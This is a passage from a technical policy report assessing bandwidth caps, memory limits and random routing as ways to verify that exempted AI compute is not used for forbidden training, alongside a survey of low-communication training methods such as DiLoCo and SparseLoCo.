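- **Ordinary training.** They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small relative of the model in the calculation, and a small mixture-of-experts model. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second in both cases.
- **Inference.** Text from Llama 2 70B produced about 10 kilobytes a second. At the same rate of one request every two seconds, an image generator reached peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. A video generator sent less, because each five-second clip took so long to compute.
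- **Low-communication training.** They trained Llama 3.1 8B again with DiLoCo, a method in which each machine trains by itself for many steps before the machines combine their changes. Here they combined every 500 steps.

The training and text results are so far apart that almost any threshold would separate them, but images are harder to separate from training. The 700 kilobytes a second came from a test on a handful of chips, and a full pod serving more users would send more. The alarm also had a second trigger, at 2 gigabytes in an hour, and a server that kept producing images at its peak rate would set it off.

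DiLoCo cut the total traffic about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes. The link was idle most of the time, but each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the alarm easily detected.

Unlike an alarm, which only reports traffic, a cap has to slow it down. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would keep forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but their own totals suggest a smaller effect for this run. Its 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to transfer at that speed, roughly 20 times as long as the ordinary run's 10 terabytes took at 2 gigabytes a second. If the host also compressed its updates a hundredfold, as the Llama calculation assumes, the transfers would take 17 minutes in all, and the limit would barely matter. The test therefore does not establish that 1 megabyte a second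 is low enough, although a treaty would not need to stop the training of a model this small, and a larger model would have more data to send.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge a more basic weakness. The monitoring program ran on the host's own machines, so the host controlled every measurement, and they call the result "trivially spoofable". In their protocol, the verifier supplies the program, but the host installs it and vouches for the figures. They suggest a stronger version in which security chips sign the figures, but they did not build it. The monitor also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts until they showed up in the hourly total. It watched the main network card and the connections inside each server, but not the separate networks that data centers use for maintenance.

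The tests also used modest hardware, with links between chips inside each server about 20 times slower than in a proper training cluster. Commercial services spread a model over dozens of chips, which may produce different traffic patterns. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also left out work other than standard training and inference. They mention research experiments and weather simulation, both of which a military may well want to run on its exempted machines.

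### How much room is left for a limit

The estimates and measurements can be compared as rates of traffic entering or leaving a single pod or server.

| Traffic or limit | Data rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary training (calculated) | 131 gigabytes a second |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training (measured) | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, during exchanges (measured) | 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
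| Llama 3.1 405B, low-communication training (calculated) | 13.1 megabytes a second |
| DeepSeek-R1, inference on 72 chips at full speed (calculated) | 1.4 megabytes a second |
| Alarm threshold in the two-server test | 1 megabyte a second |
| Image generation, peaks (measured) | 700 kilobytes a second |
| Inter-pod limit in the Llama example | 125 kilobytes a second |
| Llama 3.1 405B, inference on 128 chips (calculated) | 85 kilobytes a second |
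| Llama 2 70B, text inference (measured) | 10 kilobytes a second |

At full speed, a rack running DeepSeek-R1, a model of the same size as DeepSeek-V3, would exceed both proposed limits. Limited to 1 megabit a second, it would run at less than a tenth of its capacity. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that each chip can handle up to about 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, while the Llama example assumed about 300. The rate is higher because newer chips are faster and R1 has the same efficient mixture-of-experts design as V3.

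The limit could be raised, but then it would restrain training less. R1's gradient is larger than Llama's, and assuming ten seconds per batch, ordinary training would need about 134 gigabytes a second each way. With the same ten-thousandfold savings from low-communication methods, training would need 13.4 megabytes a second, which is only nine times what inference needs, compared with about 150 times in the Llama example. A limit high enough for R1 inference at full speed would therefore slow a low-communication training run about ninefold at most.

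Compressing the text would restore some of the difference. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens could shrink from 17 bits to less than one, which would bring R1 under their limit. Few users run their chips at full speed all the time, too. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, estimates real demand from Google's usage. Google was processing 480 trillion tokens a month with computing power equal to about 3 million H100s, which works out to around 20 kilobytes a second for a rack of 100. It used some of those chips for other work, so a rack that did only inference would have needed more bandwidth. Still, the average is far below R1's maximum. A military that processes sensor data around the clock would probably notice the limit, but one whose analysts send requests mainly during working hours might never notice it.

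According to the essay, devices that limit a rack to about 100 kilobytes a second could be ready within a year but probably would not slow training much by themselves. The essay's reason is that so much of modern training is reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin raise the same possibility but do not test it. This may be the most damaging open question about bandwidth caps, because no choice of speed limit would settle it.

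### A limiter outside the host's software

Someone other than the host has to control the component that limits bandwidth. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering company Amodo took a first step in 2026 by building a prototype that limits bandwidth at each server tray, the shelf in a rack that holds a few accelerators. They regard its success as further evidence that such limits are practical, but they give no speeds or results from attempts to defeat it.

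The prototype uses data processing units (DPUs). Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a DPU as a programmable network processor, with its own cores and memory, that takes over tasks from the server's main processor. All traffic on the connection passes through the DPU, so it can limit the rate regardless of what programs the server runs. In racks where chips on different trays also share direct links, traffic on those links bypasses the DPU, so the whole rack would have to count as the pod.

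Amodo Design has also tested a more demanding use of DPUs. To check workloads, a verifier could keep a short digital fingerprint of every piece of data that crosses a link and later compare it with what the host declared. Amodo's test used an Nvidia BlueField-3, a DPU with a 400-gigabit connection, but the chip's built-in encryption hardware processed only about 162 gigabits a second. An ordinary server with many processor cores could keep up when the packets were a realistic size, but each link would need roughly one such server, and a large site may have more than 10,000 links.

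A bandwidth limiter avoids most of this work. It only has to count data and hold back the excess. It doesn't need to read or record the data, so the host can encrypt everything before it reaches the device.

But a DPU is a computer that runs software, and each side has reason to distrust it. The verifier has to know that the host has not reprogrammed it, and the host has to know that the verifier has not hidden something in it that copies data or can shut the network down. A simpler part, such as a connection that physically cannot carry more than 1 megabit a second, may be easier to agree on because both sides can take a sample apart to check that it does nothing else.

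### What carries over to a classified site

Classified sites are unlikely to allow a foreign government's monitoring software, which rules out the alarms and dashboards used in the two-server test. Even the traffic figures alone could be sensitive, because an adversary might infer from a sudden rise that analysts had started working on a crisis.

The measured difference between training and inference also holds for secret defense work, because it comes from what the two kinds of work require. A hard limit also works there, because it produces no readings for anyone to report or falsify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that their threshold would work as a hard limit despite the monitor's slow sampling. Inspectors could send their own test data through each connection, confirm the maximum speed, seal the equipment and leave.

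Exempted pods would need a different way of choosing the limit. In the protocol of Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the verifier proposes a limit between 1 and 10 megabits per second, and a host can ask for more if it demonstrates an unusual need. An agency cannot demonstrate its needs without revealing its work, so negotiators would have to set one limit for all exempted pods of a given size. Agencies that produce images or maps would have to accept that limit or send less.

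Model loading raises a similar difficulty. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, as one remedy, passing every new model through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the model is permitted. That remedy can't be used here, because military models may be among the secrets that the exemption exists to protect. The timed switch is still an option, because inspectors can check when it opens, for how long and in which direction without knowing what passes through it.

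## Racks sized for inference: limiting memory as well as bandwidth

A cap of 1 megabit a second would hold a modern rack to a fraction of its inference speed, and a large model would take months to load. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from August 2026, proposes a cap of 1 gigabit a second in each direction, which is a thousand times looser. To compensate, the design limits the memory in each pod and stops the host from choosing which pod receives a message.

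The aim is narrower than the draft agreement's. A site may run models up to a fixed size, but the restrictions should make it uneconomic to train larger ones there. The brief mostly considers a model ten times as large as today's biggest.

### What each restriction blocks

In the worked example, a pod is one Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators with very fast links between them. The accelerators have 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, and the rack's CPUs have another 17 terabytes of slower memory. Lucid Computing chose this rack to fit a model of 6 trillion weights, its estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 6 terabytes of the fast memory and leaves about 7 for requests in progress.

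Each restriction works against a different form of training.

- The memory limit prevents a rack from holding a full training copy of a much larger model. Low-communication training normally requires such a copy at every site.
- The bandwidth cap makes it very slow to spread one copy over many racks, because the racks would have to exchange data constantly.
- The random router is aimed at pipelines, in which each rack's results have to reach a rack with the next layers. Under the design, racks cannot contact each other, and every incoming message goes through a router that picks one of at least 100 racks at random. Most of the results would arrive at racks with the wrong layers.

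The restrictions depend on each other. If every rack held all the layers, the router wouldn't hinder the computation because any destination would work, but a rack can't hold all of a much larger model. Inspectors must therefore check memory too, including undeclared storage drives, because extra storage would let a rack hold more layers and so make more deliveries useful. The brief recommends that hosts declare local storage and that the agreement limit it.

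### The traffic of a busy rack

The cap has to exceed whatever a fully used inference rack might need. Lucid Computing assumes that the model uses 400 billion of its weights for each token, so reading one token of input takes 800 billion operations. At half the rack's advertised top speed on 8-bit numbers, the rack can read

360 × 10^15 ÷ (8 × 10^11) = 450,000 tokens a second.

Text averages about four bytes per token, which comes to 1.8 megabytes a second, or 5 to 6 after a generous allowance for encryption, formatting and retries. Images need more data per token and could raise the total to 30 to 60 megabytes a second. Text output needs 1 to 2 megabytes a second, and a service that returns long lists of numbers for use in search needs perhaps 10. The proposed cap equals 125 megabytes a second, at least twice the largest of these loads.

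An independent estimate suggests that the allowance for formatting is too small, though not by enough to matter. Cankaya calculated in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that 256 H100s running a DeepSeek model would send 96 megabytes a second. Very little of that is text, because a common streaming format adds about 250 bytes of labels to every token. With the same labels, the 100,000 tokens a second that Lucid Computing expects from its rack would come to 25 megabytes a second, a fifth of the cap.

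The bandwidth cap is this high to allow for images, such as satellite pictures that a military might want AI to study. A rack that handled only text, in a compact format, could manage with a tenth of the bandwidth, and a cap that low would make every slowdown calculated below ten times as large.

The loose cap also means the pod doesn't need the timed switch that Scher and Thiergart proposed, because a 6-terabyte model takes about 13 hours to load at this speed.

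### Why 60 trillion weights fill 36 racks

Lucid Computing assumes that a host can economise with 8-bit numbers and train with 8 bytes of memory per weight instead of the usual 16. A model of 60 trillion weights then needs 480 terabytes:

480 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 36 racks.

At 16 bytes per weight, it would need 71 racks. If the host also puts training data in the ordinary processors' memory, each rack has 30.5 terabytes and 16 racks are enough.

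One common method divides the weights among the racks and has each rack fetch the weights it lacks. Every rack would receive about 120 terabytes per step, which would take 11 days under the cap, to do nine seconds of arithmetic. Low-communication training doesn't avoid the problem because it reduces the exchanges between complete copies of a model. Here a single copy spans 16 racks or more, which have to exchange results for every token.

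### The claim of a 350-fold slowdown

A pipeline suits these conditions best. The estimate of its speed goes as follows.

1. Without the cap, each rack adds enough computing power to train on 12,000 tokens a second.
2. With the model in 16 racks, each token crosses 15 boundaries on the way forward and 15 on the way back. Each crossing carries about 32 kilobytes, or 1 megabyte per token altogether. The cap lets through roughly 125 tokens a second per rack, a slowdown of about 95.
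3. Only one rack in 16 holds the layers that a given message needs, so on average the host has to send everything 16 times. The slowdown rises to about 1,500.
4. If the host can compress the data fourfold without harming the model, the slowdown falls to about 370.

Lucid Computing rounds this to "at least 350". A Claude research tool produced the whole analysis, so the number is an AI system's calculation, not a measurement. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. Product documentation that appears to come from Lucid advertises cryptographic evidence of compliance with more than 36 regulatory frameworks.

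Most of the assumptions favour the host. The estimate assumes that its chips never sit idle because of faults or scheduling gaps, that computers outside the racks coordinate the run without slowing it, and that the compression works, although researchers have shown this kind of compression only on much smaller models. With eightfold compression and an unusually narrow model, the run would still take about 140 times as long.

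One assumption, however, overstates the slowdown. The calculation uses Nvidia's advertised top speed for the rack, 720 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure applies to calculations that skip a fixed pattern of zeros, which training seldom does. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, each chip does 5,000 trillion operations a second in ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, or 360 quadrillion for the rack. An uncapped run would therefore take twice as long as the brief assumes. The capped run would take as long as before, because its chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data, so the slowdown falls from a factor of 370 to about 185. A slower rack also reads input more slowly, so negotiators could halve the cap and restore the factor of 370.

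Lucid Computing calculates that a training run on 40 trillion tokens would still take 10,000 racks about four years and cost $50 billion to $100 billion in chip time. Those racks would amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the estimated size of the New Carlisle data center. It is hard to see how a military could claim to need that many for inference.

The random router is easier to defeat than the memory limit. If the host decides which racks are connected to which router, the routing penalty can disappear, and the slowdown drops to a factor of about 25, or 12 at the corrected chip speed. The brief therefore proposes that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them, perhaps every week. After each reshuffle, a cheating host would need 30 to 70 hours per rack to move its training data through the bandwidth cap. On a classified site, reshuffling requires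 either frequent visits or a device that both governments trust to do it.

### What one rack can train

By the same 8 bytes per weight, the accelerators in one rack can hold the training state of a model with

13.5 terabytes ÷ 8 bytes ≈ 1.7 trillion weights.

Adding the ordinary processors' memory raises the maximum to about 3.8 trillion weights, though training would be slower. Models below these sizes, including some very capable ones, can be trained within one rack, so the bandwidth cap doesn't restrict them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token, trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training state would take up 12.8 terabytes, which just fits without the ordinary processors' memory, so intermediate results would have to be stored elsewhere. One rack running at 40 percent of its top speed in ordinary arithmetic would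 finish the run of about 10^25 FLOP in about two years. It would pass the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 80 days.

Several racks could also train a model of this size together. Each would hold a complete copy and need the same combined update, so random routing would hardly matter. An update of 1.6 terabytes, at one byte per weight, takes 3.6 hours to pass through the cap. A rack can do about 1,600 training steps of 4 million tokens each in that time. The low-communication methods that Lucid Computing cites exchange updates every 100 to 500 steps. With an exchange every 500 steps, the cap would slow the run about threefold, and ten racks could finish in roughly eight months if such large batches trained the model efficiently. Lucid Computing says its cap and router still prevent efficient training across racks at this size, but its formula applies no penalty to a model that fits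 in one rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a simulator, built by Rahman in 2026, that models training over internet-speed links more carefully.

The penalty rises with model size for larger models. The table applies the brief's formula to smaller models than the one it was written for, with fourfold compression and all 30.5 terabytes of memory. It assumes that the weights used per token grow in proportion to total weights and that the data crossing each boundary stay the same size. These assumptions probably overstate the slowdown for the smaller models.

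| Weights in the model | Racks per copy | Pipeline slowdown at the brief's chip speed | At the corrected speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 trillion | 1 | none | none |
| 6 trillion | 2 | 25 | 12 |
| 12 trillion | 4 | 74 | 37 |
| 60 trillion | 16 | 370 | 185 |

The second row matters most, because 6 trillion weights is the size the brief assumes for today's frontier models. On these assumptions, which are favorable to the host, 1,000 racks could train such a model on 40 trillion tokens in about three months. The design is much better at preventing a tenfold jump than at preventing a state from matching the best existing models.

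Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how large the frontier models are. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted when Fable came out that Anthropic had said nothing about its size. Thompson reports an outside estimate of 9.7 trillion weights for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90 percent interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. If the models are near the top of such ranges, pods will need more memory to run them, and the largest model that one pod can train will grow in proportion.

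### Smaller models catch up

A limit on model size limits capability only as long as better models have to be larger, and DeepSeek's results give some reason to doubt that they do. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that a version with 284 billion weights beats the older, larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on most benchmarks when both are compared before post-training. The version with 1.6 trillion weights trailed the leading models in reasoning by an estimated three to six months.

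Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, came closer still. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, which means 22.4 terabytes of training state. That is too much for the memory on one rack's accelerators but fits within the rack's total memory. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places the model very near the frontier at release, second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, Moonshot AI achieved about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its previous model.

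Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. When developers increase weights and training data together, the number of weights grows with the square root of the computation, so the number needed for a given ability would shrink by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a model as capable as today's 6-trillion-weight model would fit in the accelerators of one rack in a little over two years, and one as capable as the 60-trillion-weight model in six or seven. This forecast is rough, since the trend may not continue and recent progress has been faster in some respects, but a limit on memory needs regular revision.

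The largest model a rack can train also depends on the hardware generation. The GB300 version of the same rack has 20 terabytes of accelerator memory, according to Nvidia, enough for the training state of 2.5 trillion weights. An agreement that defined a pod as "one rack" would therefore become looser whenever the host bought racks with more memory. A limit in terabytes would avoid this, though it might eventually prevent the host from running the newest models.

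The memory limit also does not stop a host from improving a large model it already has. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, may escape bandwidth limits. LoRA also saves memory, because the other weights need no gradients or running averages. A rack that can run a model of 6 trillion weights could probably fine-tune it with LoRA. Lucid Computing leaves fine-tuning, reinforcement learning inside a rack and training smaller models to a second phase, in which a verifier would repeat samples of the computation to check them. The verifier would need access to the models or their inputs, so the second phase is not available for exempted computers.

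### Racks that only answer requests

Many AI services now search the web, query databases or run programs as well as produce text, often from the machine that runs the model. The design requires each rack to be what Lucid Computing calls a "pure inference appliance", with no connection except the channel for requests and answers. Otherwise, the host could use a rack's own connections to databases and websites to get around the router.

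Tools therefore run on computers outside the racks. Suppose an analyst asks a model to compare two shipping records. The model's answer contains a short instruction to fetch them, an outside computer does so, and the records go back through the router as part of a new request. The new request will probably reach a different rack, which has no record of the conversation, so the outside computer must resend the whole conversation. The traffic estimate already includes this repetition, but the new rack also spends time processing text that another rack has already processed. Random assignment can also overload one rack while others are idle. The brief suggests letting a busy rack withdraw for perhaps ten seconds, with limits so that a host cannot use withdrawals to steer messages.

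Lucid Computing expects little trouble for text generation, classification and search, but much more for interactive debugging, fine-tuning and experimental code. Lucid calls this the most burdensome requirement for model developers, and the requirement would be a serious obstacle for defense users who need more than inference.

The arrangement is otherwise fairly compatible with secrecy, because the router, like the bandwidth limiter, doesn't need to read what passes through it. But every classified request would pass through a router that a rival government helped design. Lucid Computing suggests open designs and parts from several suppliers, and says each side could install its own bandwidth device, one after the other on the same line.

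Inspectors would also need to look inside the racks for hidden network equipment, especially radios. According to SemiAnalysis, each of the 72 chips normally has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network card, so the design reduces a rack's outside bandwidth by a factor of almost 29,000.

### Plans for a test

In the August brief, Lucid Computing describes the system as "not yet implemented or red-teamed" and promises a prototype within months. (Red-teaming means paying skilled people to attack a system.) The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the planned red-teaming, an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid Computing will fit two servers, each with eight H100s, with bandwidth limits, random routing and other devices. The institute will choose the attacks without showing them to the company first, and the results will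 be public even if the system fails. Lucid Computing does not appear to have published any results yet.

A test with two servers can show whether the devices resist tampering and block traffic above the limit, but it cannot reproduce the main penalty in the calculation, which comes from scattering messages among at least 100 racks. The first configuration also checks which model each server has loaded and compares the work with a declared list of jobs, but an exempted agency would withhold that evidence. A test for exempted computers would have to omit those checks and measure what the cap, the router and the physical inspection can do alone.

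## Training across weakly connected machines

Every estimate so far of what a bandwidth cap would achieve depends on how little data separated machines need to exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a cheating host could train with a ten-thousandth of the usual traffic, in which case a cap of 1 megabit per second would slow a Llama-sized run about a hundredfold. With a millionth of the usual traffic, the same cap would hardly slow the run at all. The main technical threat to bandwidth caps is researchers' progress in cutting this traffic, which they have pursued for years in order to train one model across several data centers or on volunteers' computers over the internet.

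### DiLoCo step by step

Most recent methods descend from one that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind presented in *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. DiLoCo lets each group of chips, or worker, train alone for hundreds of batches before the groups combine their results:

1. Every worker starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data, typically for 500 steps.
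3. Each worker compares its new weights with the ones it started from. The difference is its update.
4. The workers average their updates.
5. A second calculation applies the average to the shared copy. It includes momentum, meaning that part of each earlier change carries over into the next one.
6. The workers collect the new shared copy and begin again.

An update is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the workers exchange one only every 500 steps, so the traffic falls 500-fold.

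Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model of 150 million weights with eight workers. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. When each worker trained alone for 1,000 steps at a time instead of 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9 percent. The largest model in these experiments had 400 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

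### Overlapping and asynchronous versions

Plain DiLoCo alternates between computation and communication, so the chips and the link each sit idle while the other is in use. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them in turn while training continues. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) achieves a similar overlap by applying each averaged update late, so that the chips can work on the next round during the transfer.

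Overlapping transfer with arithmetic saves little time under a tight cap. If a round needs C hours of arithmetic and M hours of transfer, plain DiLoCo takes C + M hours, while perfect overlap takes the longer of the two. Overlap therefore saves at most half the time, and only about 1 percent when the transfer takes a hundred times as long as the arithmetic.

The early versions also make all the workers wait for each other, so one broken machine can stop the whole run. Breakdowns are common in large training runs. According to *Agora* (2026), Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

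In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), each worker trains continuously at its own speed instead of waiting for the others. A central program on ordinary processors collects fragments of the model from whichever workers are ready, averages them and sends the result back. It can proceed with a single worker, but it usually waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. Workers that have processed more data count for more in the average. A worker that breaks down misses some rounds and picks up the current weights when it returns.

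The team trained a model of 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens with eight workers. The model averaged 69.8 percent on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 percent for one trained the ordinary way, and the two also scored nearly the same on image tests. The team then simulated breakdowns among 1.2 million chips, assuming each failed once a year. The decoupled system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that can continue on the remaining chips after a breakdown. The largest model in the published tests had 9 billion weights.

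Decoupled DiLoCo needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training, which is still far more than a cap of 1 megabit a second would allow. Its workers send one of the model's 24 fragments at every step. For the 9-billion-weight model, at two bytes a weight, each fragment is about 750 megabytes and would take about 100 minutes to send under the cap. But the system worked with two generations of Google's chips in the same run and with workers that came and went. An exempted pool may well contain pods of different ages and speeds, and a verifier should not assume that the mix would hinder joint training.

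### Compressing the updates

A host can also make each update smaller. SparseLoCo, a method introduced by Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, divides the update into blocks and sends only the largest few percent of the changes in each. It rounds each of these changes to one of four values, which can be stored in two bits. In a technique called error feedback, the worker keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to its next update, so that small changes are eventually sent.

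In the main test, eight workers trained a model with 512 million weights and exchanged updates every 15 steps. Each update shrank from 1.02 gigabytes to 17 megabytes. Because updates were also less frequent, each worker sent about 890 times less data than in ordinary training. The final loss, another measure of prediction error, was 2.70, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training and 2.76 for DiLoCo, which sent far larger updates. The values cannot be rounded much further, because with one bit per value the loss rose to 4.79.

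SparseLoCo then made possible a much larger run, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The model has 72.7 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable machines could join over the internet. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or roughly 18 H100-equivalents. Each trained alone for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then they took an average of 70 seconds to exchange updates. The run lasted about 6,200 such rounds, or three months.

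The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This was slightly higher than the 65.6 percent scored by Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text, but the model did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. *ImportAI 449* compares it to a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

Covenant-72B used just under half the computation that the draft agreement would allow for any training run, and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Its best-known predecessor, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens in late 2024, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Judging by these two runs, the computation used for training over the internet grew about eightfold in 15 months. That is close to the pace of frontier training, so the gap between internet and frontier training has stayed about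 the same.

In July 2026, Sarfi and colleagues still described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. One other run has used a bigger model but far less computation. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* training a model with 100 billion weights on 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five American data centers. The run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of its cost, and it used about 1/700 as much computation as Covenant-72B.

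Orion is still relevant to caps because no site held the whole model. Each chip held a few layers and passed intermediate results to the next over the internet, and a new design made these results 64 times smaller. Lucid Computing's estimate for its capped racks assumed only fourfold compression. With 64-fold compression, its estimated slowdown would fall from about 370-fold to about 23-fold, or 12-fold with the correction for chip speed. But two days of training cannot show whether a model trained with this much compression would perform well, and Orion's chips had connections of around 1,000 megabits a second.

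### A worked example with 8 billion weights

Lidin and colleagues report more than 146-fold compression, relative to sending 32 bits per value. Their method keeps 64 values in each block of 4,096 and uses 14 bits for each, 2 for its size and 12 for its position. A block therefore takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 uncompressed. Most estimates of training traffic, including those for bandwidth caps, assume 16 bits per value, and against that baseline the compression is 73-fold.

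In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, two servers training a model of 8 billion weights exchanged uncompressed updates every 500 steps. The table shows how long one update would take to send with and without Covenant's compression.

| Update for 8 billion weights | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 16 bits per value | 16 gigabytes | 4.4 hours | 36 hours |
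| With Covenant's compression | 219 megabytes | 3.6 minutes | 29 minutes |

How much this delays training depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. Suppose each pod has 16 H100s running at half their top speed and uses batches of about 390,000 tokens, as large as a Covenant participant's. It then finishes 500 steps in 20 minutes. If two such pods train together and wait for every transfer, a limit of 1 megabyte a second makes training take 14 times as long without compression but only 18 percent longer with it. A test without compression can therefore make a limit look strong when it would barely hinder a host that compresses its transfers.

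*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes training a model of 800 million weights across machines that shared the work on very long texts. Ordinary training over links of 300 megabits a second would have taken more than 150 days. When the data sent between machines was compressed, the model trained over the same links and predicted text as well as one trained on a fast network.

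### What each pod can contribute under a cap

The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. A larger model has a larger update, but each batch also takes proportionally longer to compute. Once the link is the bottleneck, the useful work that a pod can add to a joint run is

3 × B × H × c × r FLOP a second,

where B is the number of tokens in the pod's batch, H the number of steps between exchanges, c the compression against 16-bit values, and r the cap in bytes a second. (The 3 is six operations per weight and token, divided by two bytes per weight.) The number of chips in the pod does not appear in the formula either. Extra chips only reach the next exchange sooner and then wait longer.

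Under a cap of 1 megabit a second, a pod using Covenant's batch size, compression and 30 steps between exchanges contributes about 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP a second, less than a single H100 at half its top speed. With 500 steps between exchanges, it matches 11 H100s at that speed. A thousand such pods could do about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, a third of the estimate for Grok 4, if nothing were lost when they combined their work.

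The formula assumes that a pod receives no more data than it sends. In Covenant-72B, each participant downloaded everyone else's update, which with 20 participants means up to 40 gigabytes a round. At 1 megabit a second that takes three and a half days. To avoid this, a central machine would have to combine the updates and compress the result again, which Covenant did not do. (The published connection limits of 110 megabits a second for sending and 500 for receiving are also hard to reconcile with exchanges of 70 seconds. They would fit if each of a participant's eight chips had its own connection at those speeds.)

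A host also probably could not combine 500 steps between exchanges with 73-fold compression without harming the model. Sarfi and colleagues found that the two savings interfere with each other. With an exchange every 15 steps, sending about 3 percent of the values nearly matched ordinary training. With an exchange every 50 steps, the best results came from sending 12 to 25 percent, and the loss was still 2.78. Sending 1.6 percent, as Covenant did, gave a loss of 2.89. Training separately for longer changes more of the weights, so more of the changes are worth sending.

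This favors caps, because Scher and Thiergart simply multiplied the two savings to reach their factor of ten thousand. Covenant's settings reduce the data a participant sends by a factor of 30 × 73, or about 2,200, which is less than a quarter of their figure.

But the harm seems to shrink in larger models. Sarfi and colleagues trained models of two sizes with the same settings: 16 workers, an exchange every 50 steps, and 6 percent of the values sent. Compared with ordinary training, the loss was 0.13 higher for the model with 512 million weights and only 0.02 higher for the one with 2 billion. If that trend continues, models with hundreds of billions of weights may train well with less communication than small experiments suggest is needed.

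### Rahman's simulator

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, combined results like these in a simulator. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft agreement, and wanted to know whether a developer could train a forbidden model on clusters too small for the agreement to cover. The simulator starts with the number of operations the chips perform and multiplies it by an efficiency factor, η, to find how much computation in a single cluster would do as much good. This factor is the product of up to four others:

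- **Time apart.** Rahman models this as 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α falls as models grow. For a model of 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so 50 steps between exchanges leave 91 percent of the value. The trend comes partly from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*.
- **Compression.** On the evidence of Covenant-72B, 150-fold compression leaves 99 percent.
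- **Number of copies.** Copies that train on different data drift in different directions, and their average can be worse than any of them. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and accounts for most of the loss in the large runs.
- **Splitting the model.** If one copy spans several sites, compressing the intermediate results costs something too. With eight sites per copy and pessimistic assumptions, only 56 percent remains.

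A further adjustment covers models that are too small for the amount of training they receive because each site has limited memory.

Rahman then looked for the cheapest hardware that could reach 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft agreement's ceiling, within about two years. Each site, or node, could have at most 16 H100-equivalents. The costs below are for hardware only, and the FLOP figures account for the loss from η but not for the adjustment for model size.

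| Connection of each node | Nodes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 300 megabits a second | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 100 megabits a second | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 megabits a second | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 megabits a second | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

At 100 megabits a second, the price is about three times that of a single cluster, which a government could easily afford. The price rises 24-fold as bandwidth falls from 30 to 10 megabits a second. By Rahman's figures, a node in the 10-megabit design does only about a hundredth as much work as one in the 100-megabit design, so its chips are idle nearly all the time.

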